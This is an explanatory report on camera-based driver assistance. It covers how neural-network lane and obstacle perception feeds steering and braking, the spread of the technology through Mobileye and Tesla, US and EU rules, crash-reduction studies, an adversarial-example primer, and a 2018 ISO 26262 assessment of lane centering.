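# Learned Camera Perception in Driver-Assistance Systems: Deployment, Safety Standards and Security Testing

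## How a car keeps its lane and avoids collisions with a camera

Driver-assistance systems warn the driver of danger or take over part of the steering and braking. Many rely on a camera behind the windshield and on software that finds lane lines, vehicles, people and signs in its images. In many current cars this software uses learned perception, which is a model, usually a neural network, trained on example images. Older software used rules written by hand. Learned perception sometimes fails by accident, for example when the paint on the road has worn away or a low sun dazzles the camera. Researchers have also made it fail on purpose by changing the scene. Engineers call protection against accidental failure safety and protection against deliberate interference security. It is unclear whether security analysis has kept pace with the number of cars on sale.

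### What each function does

*Driver Assistance Technologies*, a consumer guide from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), separates functions that only warn the driver from functions that act on the car. Six functions that commonly use the forward camera differ as follows.

| Function | What it does | Authority over the car |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-departure warning (LDW) | Alerts the driver when the car drifts over a lane line | None |
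| Forward-collision warning (FCW) | Alerts the driver to an impending crash with something ahead | None |
| Traffic-sign recognition (TSR) | Reads signs, chiefly speed limits, for the driver or the car | None in many cars; in some it adjusts the cruise-control speed |
| Lane-keeping assist (LKA) | Steers a drifting car back into its lane | Brief steering |
| Automatic emergency braking (AEB) | Brakes when a collision is imminent | Brief braking, often hard |
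| Automated lane centering (ALC) | Holds the car in the middle of its lane | Continuous steering |

Lane-keeping assist may brake or accelerate individual wheels as well as steer, according to NHTSA. Emergency braking comes in two forms. Dynamic brake support adds force when the driver brakes too gently, and crash imminent braking acts when the driver has not braked.

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed on a sustained basis while a human supervises. An example is a system that combines lane centering with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the vehicle in front. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes warnings, emergency braking and lane-keeping assist from driving automation because they intervene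 only momentarily. NHTSA's guide, by contrast, lists lane-keeping assist as an example of continuous assistance with steering. Under both classifications, the person in the driver's seat remains the driver.

PAVE, an education group, states in its handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that people are driving whenever driver-support features are engaged, even with their feet off the pedals. SAE's chart, as printed in SAE Update (2022), adds that "you must steer, brake or accelerate as needed to maintain safety". Under the SAE definitions, a person who stops watching the road is still the driver, because the role depends on the system's design and not on what the person does. Drivers need time to step in, however. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) takes 2.5 seconds as the average reaction time to a road hazard, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 70 meters.

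### From a camera frame to the steering

A lane-centering system turns images into steering many times a second. In the typical design that Sato and colleagues describe, the software first crops the frame to a much smaller area near the center, where the lane lines should be. Cropping improves accuracy and, as they note in their conference slides, keeps roadside objects out of the network's input, so anything on the road surface matters far more than anything beside it.

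A neural network then outputs points along the left and right lane lines. Because the lines change little between consecutive frames, many designs use a recurrent network, which carries over information from earlier frames and gives steadier results. A curve-fitting routine turns the points into two smooth curves, and the software sets the desired path midway between them. If, at some distance ahead, the left line is 1.7 m to the left of the car's center and the right line is 1.9 m to the right, the path there is 0.1 m to the right of the car's center. An error in the position of either line shifts the path by half that error.

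Next, a controller calculates a steering angle that will keep the car on the path. A proportional-integral-derivative controller computes its correction from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Model predictive control instead calculates the car's motion a short way ahead and selects the steering that keeps the car closest to the path within physical limits.

The last step caps how quickly the steering angle can change. Sato and colleagues tested openpilot, an open-source system from comma.ai, with a cap of 0.25° per 10-millisecond control step. Even if one bad frame made the controller command 90°, the steering angle could change by no more than 1.25° before the next frame arrived, and at 45 mph the car would move sideways by at most 0.3 mm. One misread frame is therefore harmless, but a misreading that persists is more serious because every steering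 movement changes where the camera points and so what the next frame shows.

Some systems no longer use these stages. In 2021, comma.ai began shipping models that used neither lane lines nor hand-coded features, according to its release notes for *openpilot 0.11*. From version 0.9.6, the network directly predicts how sharply the car's path should curve, as described in the notes for *openpilot 0.9.7*. In such a design, steering no longer depends on fitted lines that an engineer could compare with the painted lane markings.

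### From a camera frame to the brakes

Emergency braking also starts with detection. A network searches the frame for vehicles and pedestrians and marks the position and size of each. The software must then work out whether an object is in the car's path and how soon the car would reach it.

A single camera does not measure distance, but software can infer it from geometry, for instance from where a vehicle's wheels meet the road in the image. Small errors in the image cause large distance errors when the vehicle is far away. *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, by Stein, Mano and Shashua, derives bounds on how accurately software can estimate distance and closing speed from one camera for adaptive cruise control.

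For braking, the more useful quantity is time to collision (TTC). UNECE's *Regulation No 131* (2014), a United Nations rule on emergency braking for trucks and buses, defines it as distance divided by relative speed:

TTC = gap ÷ closing speed

Suppose a car at 80 km/h comes up behind one travelling at 20 km/h. The closing speed is 60 km/h, or 16.7 meters per second. At a gap of 50 m, the time to collision is 50 ÷ 16.7, or 3.0 seconds.

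A camera is better suited to this sum than it first appears. *Time to Contact Relative to a Planar Surface* explains that one camera cannot recover distance or speed without further information, such as the size of the object, but can recover the ratio between them. The reason is that an object's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance. If the width grows from w₁ to w₂ over a short time Δt at constant closing speed, the object's true size and the focal length of the camera both cancel out:

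TTC = Δt × w₁ ÷ (w₂ − w₁)

In *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, Dagan, Mano and colleagues (2004) describe a warning system that computes time to contact from the size and position of vehicles in the image, without a three-dimensional model of the scene. They tested it by driving on highways and test tracks.

The method is sensitive to small errors in measuring the image. If the slower car in the example is 36 pixels wide at 50 m, its image has grown by only about 1.2 pixels in the preceding tenth of a second. Overestimating that growth by half a pixel lowers the estimated time to collision from 3.0 to about 2.1 seconds, and underestimating it by half a pixel raises the estimate above 5 seconds. Practical systems smooth their estimates over many frames, and many cars add a radar, which measures distance and closing speed directly.

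The system must then decide when to brake. Under the UN regulation, it warns the driver first, then brakes with a demanded deceleration of at least 4 m/s². It may not begin emergency braking while the time to collision is above 3.0 seconds, and the driver can override it at any point. In the example, braking at a steady 4 m/s² uses about 35 m of the gap to remove the 16.7 m/s of closing speed, so the brakes must act before the time to collision falls to 2.1 seconds. A car that brakes twice as hard can wait until it falls to about 1 second. Waiting gives the driver a chance to react and the software more frames to confirm that the obstacle exists.

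Confirmation matters because detectors make two kinds of error. If the detector misses a real obstacle, a false negative, the car does not brake, and an inattentive driver has no backup. If it detects an obstacle that isn't there, a false positive, the car brakes needlessly, possibly with another vehicle close behind. UNECE's regulation also includes a caution against false warnings and false braking frequent enough to encourage drivers to switch the system off, which would leave them without help when a real obstacle appears. Designers can raise the confidence level required for braking, which reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

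False positives also have to be extremely rare. At 20 frames a second, a camera delivers 72,000 frames an hour. If a car braked on single frames and one frame in a million was wrong, it would brake needlessly about once every 14 hours of driving. The UN procedure tests for false positives by driving the vehicle at 50 km/h between two parked cars 4.5 m apart, where it must neither warn nor brake. The US rule for light vehicles, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, limits unwarranted braking in its false-activation tests to less than 0.25 g above what manual braking would produce. The rule sets a compliance date of September 2029, but litigation and a regulatory freeze have left its future uncertain (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

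### Written rules and trained models

Older lane finders contained an engineer's description of what a lane line looks like. *Multi-model approach for autonomous driving* (2026) goes through the classic steps. The software blurs the image to suppress noise and looks for places where brightness changes sharply. It thins these to narrow edges and joins weak edges to strong ones, a procedure named after John Canny. It then masks out everything except a triangle or trapezium of road. Finally the Hough transform searches for straight lines, each described by an angle θ and a distance r from the origin of the image:

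r = x cos θ + y sin θ

Each edge pixel (x, y) could lie on many lines, each described by a pair of values, r and θ. A pair that fits many pixels probably describes a real line in the image. Some designs then fit a lane model to the result and discard outlying points, as *Evaluating Low-Resource Lane Following Algorithms for Compute-Constrained Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes.

The weakness of these methods is that shadows and tar seams have edges too. *Deep Learning-Based Road Lane Quality Assessment from Egocentric Dashcam Video* (2026) lists shadows, changing light, worn markings and obstructions among the conditions that disrupt them, and describes learned methods as much more robust. Pedestrian detection went through an intermediate stage in which, according to *Real-Time Pedestrian Detection on IoT Edge Devices* (2024), engineers chose the features by hand, typically counts of edge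 directions in each small block of the image, and trained only the classifier.

A deep network learns the features as well. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the correct answer for each image in a large labelled collection and adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the error. *Real-Time Lane Detection via Efficient Feature Alignment and Covariance Optimization* (2026) sorts lane detectors trained this way into three families. Segmentation methods label every pixel as lane or background, anchor methods adjust a set of preset candidate lines, and curve methods predict the parameters of a curve.

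This gain in robustness makes inspection harder. If a hand-written detector misclassifies a shadow as a lane line, an engineer can trace the error to a threshold and change it. A neural network's code specifies multiplications and additions, and it would be the same if the network had learned to find cats. The network distinguishes lane lines from shadows using a very large number of weights, none of which has a meaning on its own that a reviewer could check. Tools for analysing networks give partial insight, but engineers learn how a network behaves mainly by running it on images, and testing covers only the conditions that someone thought to include. The US braking tests, for example, exclude rain and fog and require sensors free of debris.

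### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. Researchers described the effect in deep image classifiers in 2013, and others later produced it in the physical world, for example with stickers on traffic signs. Given an image x and a model f, the attacker looks for a change δ, within some limit on size or appearance, such that f(x + δ) is wrong. Random noise of the same size seldom has this effect. A deliberate change works because it shifts many pixels in the directions that most affect the output, and the small effects add up.

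In a physical-world adversarial attack, the attacker alters an object in the scene rather than the image file. This is harder because the altered object has to work from a range of distances and angles, in different light, after printing and through the camera's optics. An attack on lane centering must also keep working while the car moves in response to it.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate how each pixel influences the output. Sato and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, which they argue is realistic because a person can buy or rent the same car and reverse-engineer it, or pick a system with public source code. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the internals and can only supply inputs and observe outputs. The attacker can get around this limit through transfer,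 which means computing a change to the input on a model they can inspect and relying on it to mislead the target too. This often partly works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar features, but an attack that succeeds on one model may fail on another.

An attack succeeds at the model level if it makes the network's output wrong, but it succeeds at the system level only if it makes the whole car behave wrongly. Because of the steering cap, an attack that completely fools the network for one frame moves the car by only a fraction of a millimeter. Smoothing over frames, a second sensor or an alert driver may also reduce or correct an error. Model-level results alone are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous an attack is on the road.

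### The faded line and the altered line

If a lane line is worn almost to nothing, the network may place it half a meter too far left and the car will follow, even though the camera works and the software runs exactly as written. This safety problem is called a functional insufficiency, a limit of performance that causes harm although nothing has broken. The standard ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, while the older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions such as a failed processor.

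If someone alters a fresh line so that the network makes the same half-meter error, the car follows the same wrong path, and a record of its steering might look identical. But this is a security problem, and much of the reasoning about the worn line no longer applies. Engineers can estimate how often cars meet badly worn markings, collect images of them, retrain the network and argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small. They can't estimate the frequency of an attack from mileage, because the attacker chooses the place and time and can repeat whatever works. Someone who knows the retrained network can also search it for a new weakness. The supervising driver has less warning too, because an altered line may look ordinary until the car begins to drift, whereas a worn line is visible from the driver's seat and gives a reason to take the wheel.

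## How learned vision became standard equipment

The supplier Mobileye, founded in Israel in 1999, has played a large part in the history of cameras in cars. It designs a chip called EyeQ that detects lane lines, vehicles, pedestrians and signs in images from a windshield camera. Mobileye sells carmakers the chip and software together, so a change in its methods reaches cars of many brands. By the end of 2025, its chips had gone into more than 230 million vehicles, according to its *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report to US regulators.

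### From hand-designed features to deep networks

The first EyeQ chip came several years before deep learning took over computer vision. Stein, Rushinek and colleagues (2005) designed its circuits to support a family of vision algorithms, as they described in *A Computer Vision System on a Chip*. The early chips' engines performed heavy computations such as tracking and pattern classification, according to Electronic Design's *Automotive Imaging ICs Keep An "Eye" On The Road*.

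Even then, the software relied partly on machine learning. A pedestrian detector that Mobileye engineers published in 2004 combined hand-chosen edge features, measured separately for each part of a possible pedestrian, with small trained classifiers.

The second chip, which went into production around 2010, was six times as powerful as the first. Design & Reuse's *Mobileye's System-on-Chip Delivers 2nd Generation Solution for Visual Recognition and Interpretation* describes a single chip that recognized lanes, vehicles and pedestrians and combined camera and radar data. According to 2015 lecture slides by Mobileye's co-founder, Amnon Shashua, a camera working without radar warned of collisions in 2011, ran adaptive cruise control and partial emergency braking in 2013, and applied the brakes fully in 2015. Cars were therefore braking on camera images alone before deep networks went into production.

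A sudden improvement in image recognition made deep networks attractive. In the ImageNet contest, software sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and makes an error when the right class is not among its five best guesses. Shashua recounts in *Computer vision, wearable computing and the future of transportation* that the best error rate was 25.8% in 2011. A deep network cut it to 16.4% in 2012, and by 2015 the best networks had reached about 4.8%, slightly below an estimated 5.1% for humans.

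Shashua expected the gain for driving to come from context. Where lane marks were missing, a network could infer a path from the whole scene. It could also label every pixel as road or not road, which helps with curbs and guard rails that don't fit well in a bounding box. He cautioned that networks had up to 1.5 billion parameters, needed huge training sets and were not built to run in real time, and that academic work on labelling pixels was still "sketchy".

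Mobileye's third chip, 48 times as powerful as the first, brought deep networks into customers' cars. It was in mass production from the first quarter of 2015, according to Eyes of Things' *The Future of Computer Vision and Automated Driving by Prof. Amnon Shashua*. Tesla used the chip in Autopilot, which Wccftech's *The Tesla AutoPilot* describes as the first deep network deployed on the road, used for free-space labelling, path planning and general object detection. The claim seems to come from Mobileye itself, because a Tesla owner's notes on a company presentation, posted by calisnow (2016) in *Testing the wisdom of crowds*, record the same "industry first". Tesla switched on Autopilot's lane centering in October 2015, so late 2015 is the best available date for when deep networks began helping to steer cars on sale.

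Shipments then grew more than thirteenfold in eleven years. The figures through 2014 are from Shashua's slides, those for 2015 to 2017 are from Mobileye (2018), and the last two are from the annual report, whose count includes a small number of complete multi-camera systems.

| Period | EyeQ chips shipped |
|---|---|
| 2007–2012, total | 1.0 million |
| 2013 | 1.3 million |
| 2014 | 2.7 million |
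| 2015 | 4.4 million |
| 2016 | 6.0 million |
| 2017 | 8.7 million |
| 2024 | 29.0 million |
| 2025 | 35.7 million |

Only about 5 million chips, or 2% of the total, had shipped before 2015. But older designs stayed on sale after deep networks arrived, and Mobileye does not publish how many vehicles run deep networks. The 230 million figure is therefore an upper limit on the number of Mobileye-equipped cars that use them. It also includes vehicles that have since been scrapped.

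Mobileye's *The Evolution of EyeQ* explains that later chips have dedicated circuits for deep networks. The company still runs model-based techniques beside these networks, according to its annual report, so that one can compensate for the other's errors. The report says Mobileye doesn't rely on learning alone because networks can learn shortcuts, pick up mistakes that are common in their training data, and fail in rare situations that engineers must then find and fix one at a time.

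### Tesla's own networks and the end of its radar

Tesla's first Autopilot cars had one forward camera, a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors around the body. Tesla's partnership with Mobileye ended in 2016, after a Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Model S driver. Shashua said Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety" with what was only a driver-assistance system. Mobileye added that its technology at the time did not cover vehicles crossing the car's path.

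In October 2016 Tesla began building cars with eight cameras, a radar, twelve ultrasonic sensors and an Nvidia computer running Tesla's own neural networks. At first the new cars lacked emergency braking, collision warning and lane holding, which the older cars had provided using the old supplier's software. Consumer Reports, the product-testing organization, lowered its ratings of the cars before emergency braking returned in the spring of 2017, initially only at low speeds. Tesla replaced the Nvidia computer with one of its own design in 2019.

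In May 2021 Tesla stopped fitting radar to Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America, and the Model S and Model X followed in early 2022. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argued that when radar and vision disagree the software has to choose one, and that vision is much more precise. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said at a conference in June 2021 that the radar sometimes reported a bridge as a stationary obstacle. He said it could also lose and regain track of a car that braked hard, which disrupted the combined estimate from radar and vision. His team had instead trained a network to estimate distance and speed from video. The training set held about a million ten-second clips, which software had labelled after recording, using what happened later in each clip as well as earlier.

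Critics objected that Tesla had given up a direct measurement that works even in fog or darkness, when a camera may see little. In its annual report, Mobileye makes the general argument for a second sensor, which is that if two subsystems fail independently, the system fails only when both fail at once. If each missed one obstacle in 10,000, together they would miss one in 100 million.

That calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, and it covers only missed obstacles. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car brakes for the false alarms of both. If both must agree, false alarms become rare, but the car misses every obstacle that either sensor misses. Musk's complaint about disagreement between the sensors concerns this choice. Designers who keep radar usually avoid both extremes by weighting each sensor according to the situation, for instance by giving less weight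 to a radar echo from a stationary object when the camera doesn't confirm it.

The evidence on Tesla's decision to drop radar is mixed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body that insurers fund, and Consumer Reports both withdrew safety endorsements from the cars without radar, then restored them after testing the cars on a track. Those tests are unlikely to reveal rare false alarms. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in about 416,000 Tesla cars from model years 2021 and 2022, based on 354 complaints. Complaints are a poor measure of frequency, and cars with radar also brake unnecessarily, so the number doesn't show whether dropping radar made the problem worse. NHTSA has since also investigated how Tesla's system performs in poor visibility.

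Most other makers kept radar. General Motors and Ford combine it with cameras in their hands-free highway systems. Subaru's EyeSight system long did without radar in another way, by measuring distance from the small difference between the views of two forward cameras set apart. Mobileye's SuperVision system, which requires the driver to keep watching the road, uses 11 cameras, with radar optional. Carmakers had received more than 350,000 units by the end of 2025. Mobileye's planned Chauffeur system, which would let drivers look away, adds radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

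openpilot reached the road by a different route. In October 2016 NHTSA asked comma.ai for safety information about a driver-assistance kit that it planned to sell. The company's founder, George Hotz, canceled the kit and a month later published the software as open source. Owners install it on a windshield-mounted device that sends commands through the car's existing steering and cruise-control interfaces, and it now supports more than 300 models. On many of them it still uses the factory radar. The number of users is tiny beside Mobileye's, but anyone can read the code, which is one reason security researchers chose it for their tests.

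### Ratings, a voluntary commitment and the law

Buyers had to pay extra for most of these functions at first. In his slides, Shashua attributes their spread to safety ratings and regulation. Euro NCAP, which publishes star ratings for cars sold in Europe, began scoring emergency braking for cars ahead in 2014 and for pedestrians in 2016. Carmakers that wanted five stars then had a strong reason to fit the equipment on every car, and one camera served several scored functions.

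The US government's ratings have changed more slowly. In December 2024 NHTSA decided to add lane-keeping assist and pedestrian emergency braking to its New Car Assessment Program from model year 2026, but it later postponed the change by one model year (NHTSA, 2025).

In the United States, a voluntary commitment did more to make emergency braking standard. In March 2016, 20 carmakers that sold nearly all US cars promised NHTSA and IIHS that they would make it standard on almost all their light vehicles by September 2022. By the end of 2023, all 20 had fitted it to at least 95% of their vehicles, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. The required performance was modest, since a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph.

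In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 requires the following functions on cars and vans, first on newly approved vehicle types and two years later on every new vehicle.

| Function | New types | All new vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| AEB for vehicles and obstacles ahead | July 2022 | July 2024 |
| Emergency lane keeping | July 2022 | July 2024 |
| AEB for pedestrians and cyclists | July 2024 | July 2026 |

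Emergency lane keeping helps when the car leaves its lane, or is about to, and a collision may be imminent. It is a form of lane-keeping assist, so the regulation doesn't require continuous lane centering. Manufacturers got two more years to add it to vehicles with hydraulic power steering. The driver may switch these functions off, but they come back on at the next start. The same regulation requires intelligent speed assistance, which gets the speed limit from a camera that reads signs, a map, or both. This requirement also gave manufacturers a reason to fit traffic-sign recognition.

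The US standard, FMVSS 127, requires much more of the braking than the 2016 commitment did. According to Harris and colleagues, cars must avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes must engage at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

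The task gets disproportionately harder at higher speeds because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², a car needs about 8 m to stop from 40 km/h but 48 m from 100 km/h (62 mph). At 100 km/h, it also travels 14 m in each half-second that the software spends confirming the obstacle. The detector must therefore identify the obstacle while it is far away and small in the image, when a false alarm is most likely.

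Carmakers petitioned against the rule within weeks. In November 2024, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in one pedestrian test but rejected the other requests. On January 17, 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's main trade group, asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. Three days later the incoming Trump administration froze new regulations, and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) delayed the effective date of the amendments to March 20. The court put the case on hold in February 2025, and it remained unresolved in November 2026.

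As of December 2026, the compliance date for NHTSA's automatic emergency braking mandate is still September 1, 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The agency must take public comments and issue a final rule before the delay takes effect, although the headline of its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes it sound final.

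NHTSA says it proposed the delay because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, the systems in model year 2025 cars struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Land Line's *NHTSA* also quotes the proposal's concern that makers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so could not sell them. The Alliance says that the rule as written would make cars brake unpredictably. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a statement by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, that the delay is unnecessary and endangers everyone on the road. The group finds the delay especially odd because the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

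The American and European regulations set performance requirements and let the manufacturer choose the method. A car that passed the tests with radar and hand-written rules, without a neural network, would comply. In practice the requirements favor learned vision, because trained networks outperform older methods at tasks such as telling a pedestrian from a post in poor light. But a regulator who checks only the braking does not need to examine what the network learned or which images it was trained on.

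### What the crash data show

The largest study of emergency braking comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data through MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. Its January 2025 results cover 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 and 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states. The carmakers' records list the functions each vehicle had.

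Analysts can't simply compare crash counts, because cars with the equipment may travel further or have more careful owners. The usual solution, which PARTS adopted, is to compare crashes that the function should prevent with crashes that it shouldn't affect. A car's own emergency braking should stop it from hitting the vehicle in front, but does little to stop others from hitting it from behind. With R as the ratio of relevant crashes to unaffected ones:

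reduction = 1 − (R with AEB ÷ R without AEB)

PARTS found that the function reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49%, after adjusting for differences in drivers and conditions. This means that if cars without it hit the vehicle ahead 1,000 times for every 1,000 times another vehicle runs into them, cars with it would hit the vehicle ahead 510 times. The reduction was larger in newer cars, at 52% for model years 2021 to 2023 compared with 46% for 2015 to 2017.

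The rise from 46% to 52% coincides with the spread of deep networks, but the study doesn't isolate their effect. It pools cars with cameras, radar or both, and better radars, faster brakes and higher operating speeds arrived in the same years. An earlier IIHS study found that forward-collision warning with automatic braking halved rear-end strikes in crashes from 2010 to 2014. Deep networks weren't yet in production, so most of the benefit in this type of crash didn't depend on them.

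Pedestrian braking relies more on recognition, and estimates of its benefit vary. PARTS found a 9% reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. In 2022, IIHS reported that pedestrian crash rates were 27% lower for cars with pedestrian braking, but it found no difference on unlit roads in the dark. The two studies count different crashes, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Neither study separates cars with learned detectors from cars with older ones.

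IIHS compared the crash rates of cars with and without lane-departure warning from 2009 to 2015. Rates of single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes were 11% lower with the warning, and rates of such crashes with injuries were 21% lower. The warning depends on a camera, but nearly all of the crashes happened before late 2015, so the result is evidence for the older kind of vision. The benefit was also limited because many drivers kept the systems off. When IIHS researchers checked cars brought in to dealerships, only about half had their lane systems switched on, compared with 93% for front crash prevention.

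The evidence for partial automation (SAE Level 2) is weaker still. In 2024 IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of Nissan and BMW cars with such systems. They found no convincing benefit beyond that of the cars' crash-avoidance functions. Insurance and police records show whether a car had the system but not whether the driver was using it, so a modest benefit or harm could go unnoticed. PARTS also found that more than 90% of model year 2023 vehicles in its data had emergency braking and lane-departure warning, so future studies will have few new cars without these functions for comparison.

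## ISO 26262 applied to lane centering: the US government's 2018 assessment

Carmakers must decide how carefully to build a function before they have crash statistics for it. For electronic faults, the industry uses ISO 26262, a functional safety standard first issued in 2011. Compliance is voluntary in the United States, and no federal safety standard covered lane centering in 2018.

Carmakers seldom publish their ISO 26262 analyses, but the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, part of the US Department of Transportation, has published one of its own. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) applies the standard's concept phase, which comes before engineers choose parts or write code, to a generic lane-centering system. The team did the work for NHTSA between July 2015 and October 2016, using the 2011 edition of the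 standard. The requirements in the report are illustrative and do not represent NHTSA's official position.

### Defining the system and finding its hazards

The first step is to define the "item", meaning the system under analysis and its boundary. Volpe's item includes the lane detection sensors, the control module that computes the steering, the driver's switches and displays, the sensors that check whether the driver is attentive, and the wiring between them. The steering and brakes are outside the boundary, and Volpe analyzed them separately.

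The assessment also excludes perception failures that don't come from faulty electronics, such as those due to poor lighting, because ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. The assessment therefore leaves out cases where a working camera misplaces a worn lane line, which ISO 21448 now covers.

The next step is to find the hazards. ISO 26262 doesn't prescribe a method, and Becker and colleagues used three.

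- A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) lists everything the system does and applies guidewords such as "more than intended" or "incorrect direction" to each function. For the function that calculates the steering needed to return to the path, "incorrect direction" gives a command that steers the car away from it. With 24 functions and seven guidewords, the analysts found 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could lead to a hazard.
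- Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) works from the top down. It treats the car as a control loop and looks for situations in which a command would be unsafe because it is missing, too strong, too late or too long. The analysts found 48 unsafe commands and 1,005 possible causes, including an intermittent connection between the lane sensor and the control module.
- A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up, starting with the ways each component can fail. It produced 53 failure modes and 211 potential faults.

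The first two methods gave almost the same hazards, which the analysts merged into a list of five. That agreement is some evidence that the list is complete, although one team did both analyses with the same system boundary.

### Rating a hazard

ISO 26262 rates each hazard on three scales.

| Scale | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the harm | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
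| Exposure to the driving situation | E0: incredible | E4: high probability |
| Controllability by the people involved | C0: controllable in general | C3: difficult to control or uncontrollable |

The standard then gives the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) in a lookup table. For ratings of 1 and above, the table is equivalent to adding the three numbers:

S + E + C = 10 → ASIL D; 9 → C; 8 → B; 7 → A; 6 or less → QM

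QM stands for quality management and means that the maker's ordinary quality controls are enough.

One hazard Volpe identified is "excessive lateral adjustment", in which the system steers the car out of its lane. In Becker and colleagues' example, the car is traveling at 40 to 100 km/h on an undivided highway and could hit another vehicle head-on. Such a crash can kill, so severity is S3. This kind of driving takes up more than 10% of operating time, so exposure is E4. The example assumes Level 3 automation, in which the driver doesn't have to watch the road and may not take over promptly, so controllability is C3. These ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D.

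The analysts defined 48 driving situations by speed, road type, driver maneuver and the presence of pedestrians, and kept the worst result for each hazard. They rated excessive steering ASIL D, even for Level 2 systems with an attentive driver. ASIL D requires the highest rating on all three scales, so they must have judged at least one situation difficult or impossible for an alert driver to control. They also assumed that the system's steering torque had no limit. A real design may limit it, for example to 3 newton-meters, so that the driver can overpower the system. A dependable limit might lower the rating.

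The rating for too little steering depends on whether the driver is paying attention. If the system fails to follow the road at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, the car may leave the road and hit a rigid obstacle. Becker and colleagues rate this hazard S3, E4 and C3, again ASIL D, for a Level 2 driver who isn't paying attention. For an attentive driver, their highest rating is ASIL B, which implies C1 ("simply controllable") if severity and exposure are unchanged.

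The rating therefore differs by two grades depending on whether the driver is paying attention. Becker and colleagues rated Level 2 systems with both attentive and inattentive drivers because drivers were reportedly misusing the systems. They cite one study in which distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a sound or vibration warning, and others in which drivers took about 10 seconds to refocus on the road. At 100 km/h, a car travels 19 m in 0.7 seconds and 278 m in 10 seconds.

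### Five safety goals and 73 requirements

Each hazard becomes a safety goal, a top-level requirement that inherits the hazard's ASIL.

| Safety goal | Level 1, and Level 2 with an attentive driver | Level 2 with an inattentive driver, and Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent insufficient steering that lets the car leave its lane | B | D |
| Prevent excessive steering that takes the car out of its lane | D | D |
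| Prevent unexpected loss of lane centering | B | D |
| Ensure a proper transition of control between driver and system | B | D (at Levels 4 and 5, only if a person can take control) |
| Coordinate steering with other systems, such as stability control | B | D |

On this reasoning, a manufacturer that can't show that its Level 2 system keeps the driver attentive must meet all five goals at ASIL D.

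None of these ratings estimates how often a fault will occur. Exposure describes the driving situation, and the ASIL determines how much work engineers must do to make faults rare or harmless. Field data could have shown which faults were happening, but there was little of it. The appendices to NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018) describe a search of recalls for model years 2002 to 2015, which found none directly attributable to lane keeping or lane centering.

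The assessment also covered 12 owner complaints. The most common problem was that the system was unavailable or didn't intervene when needed. Most complaints that gave a cause cited a software algorithm error, though owners may not know how the system works. The lack of recalls is weak evidence of safety, because few cars had lane centering at the time and the national crash databases had no code for such failures.

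Becker and colleagues derived 47 functional safety requirements from the goals and the fault analyses, and 20 of these concern the control module. For example, the module must detect its own electronic failures, and it must move to a safe state and warn the driver if the steering it calculates exceeds the permitted limit. A safe state is a way of operating without unreasonable risk. The system may switch off if the driver is attentive, but otherwise it may have to keep steering until the driver responds, or bring the car to a stop.

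The choice of safe state affects how much duplicate hardware the car needs. A fail-safe design can use two controllers and shut down when they disagree. A fail-operational design must keep working after a first fault, so it may use three controllers and let two outvote a faulty third.

The analysts added 26 safety requirements that fall outside the standard's concept phase, for a total of 73.

### What the study requires of the camera

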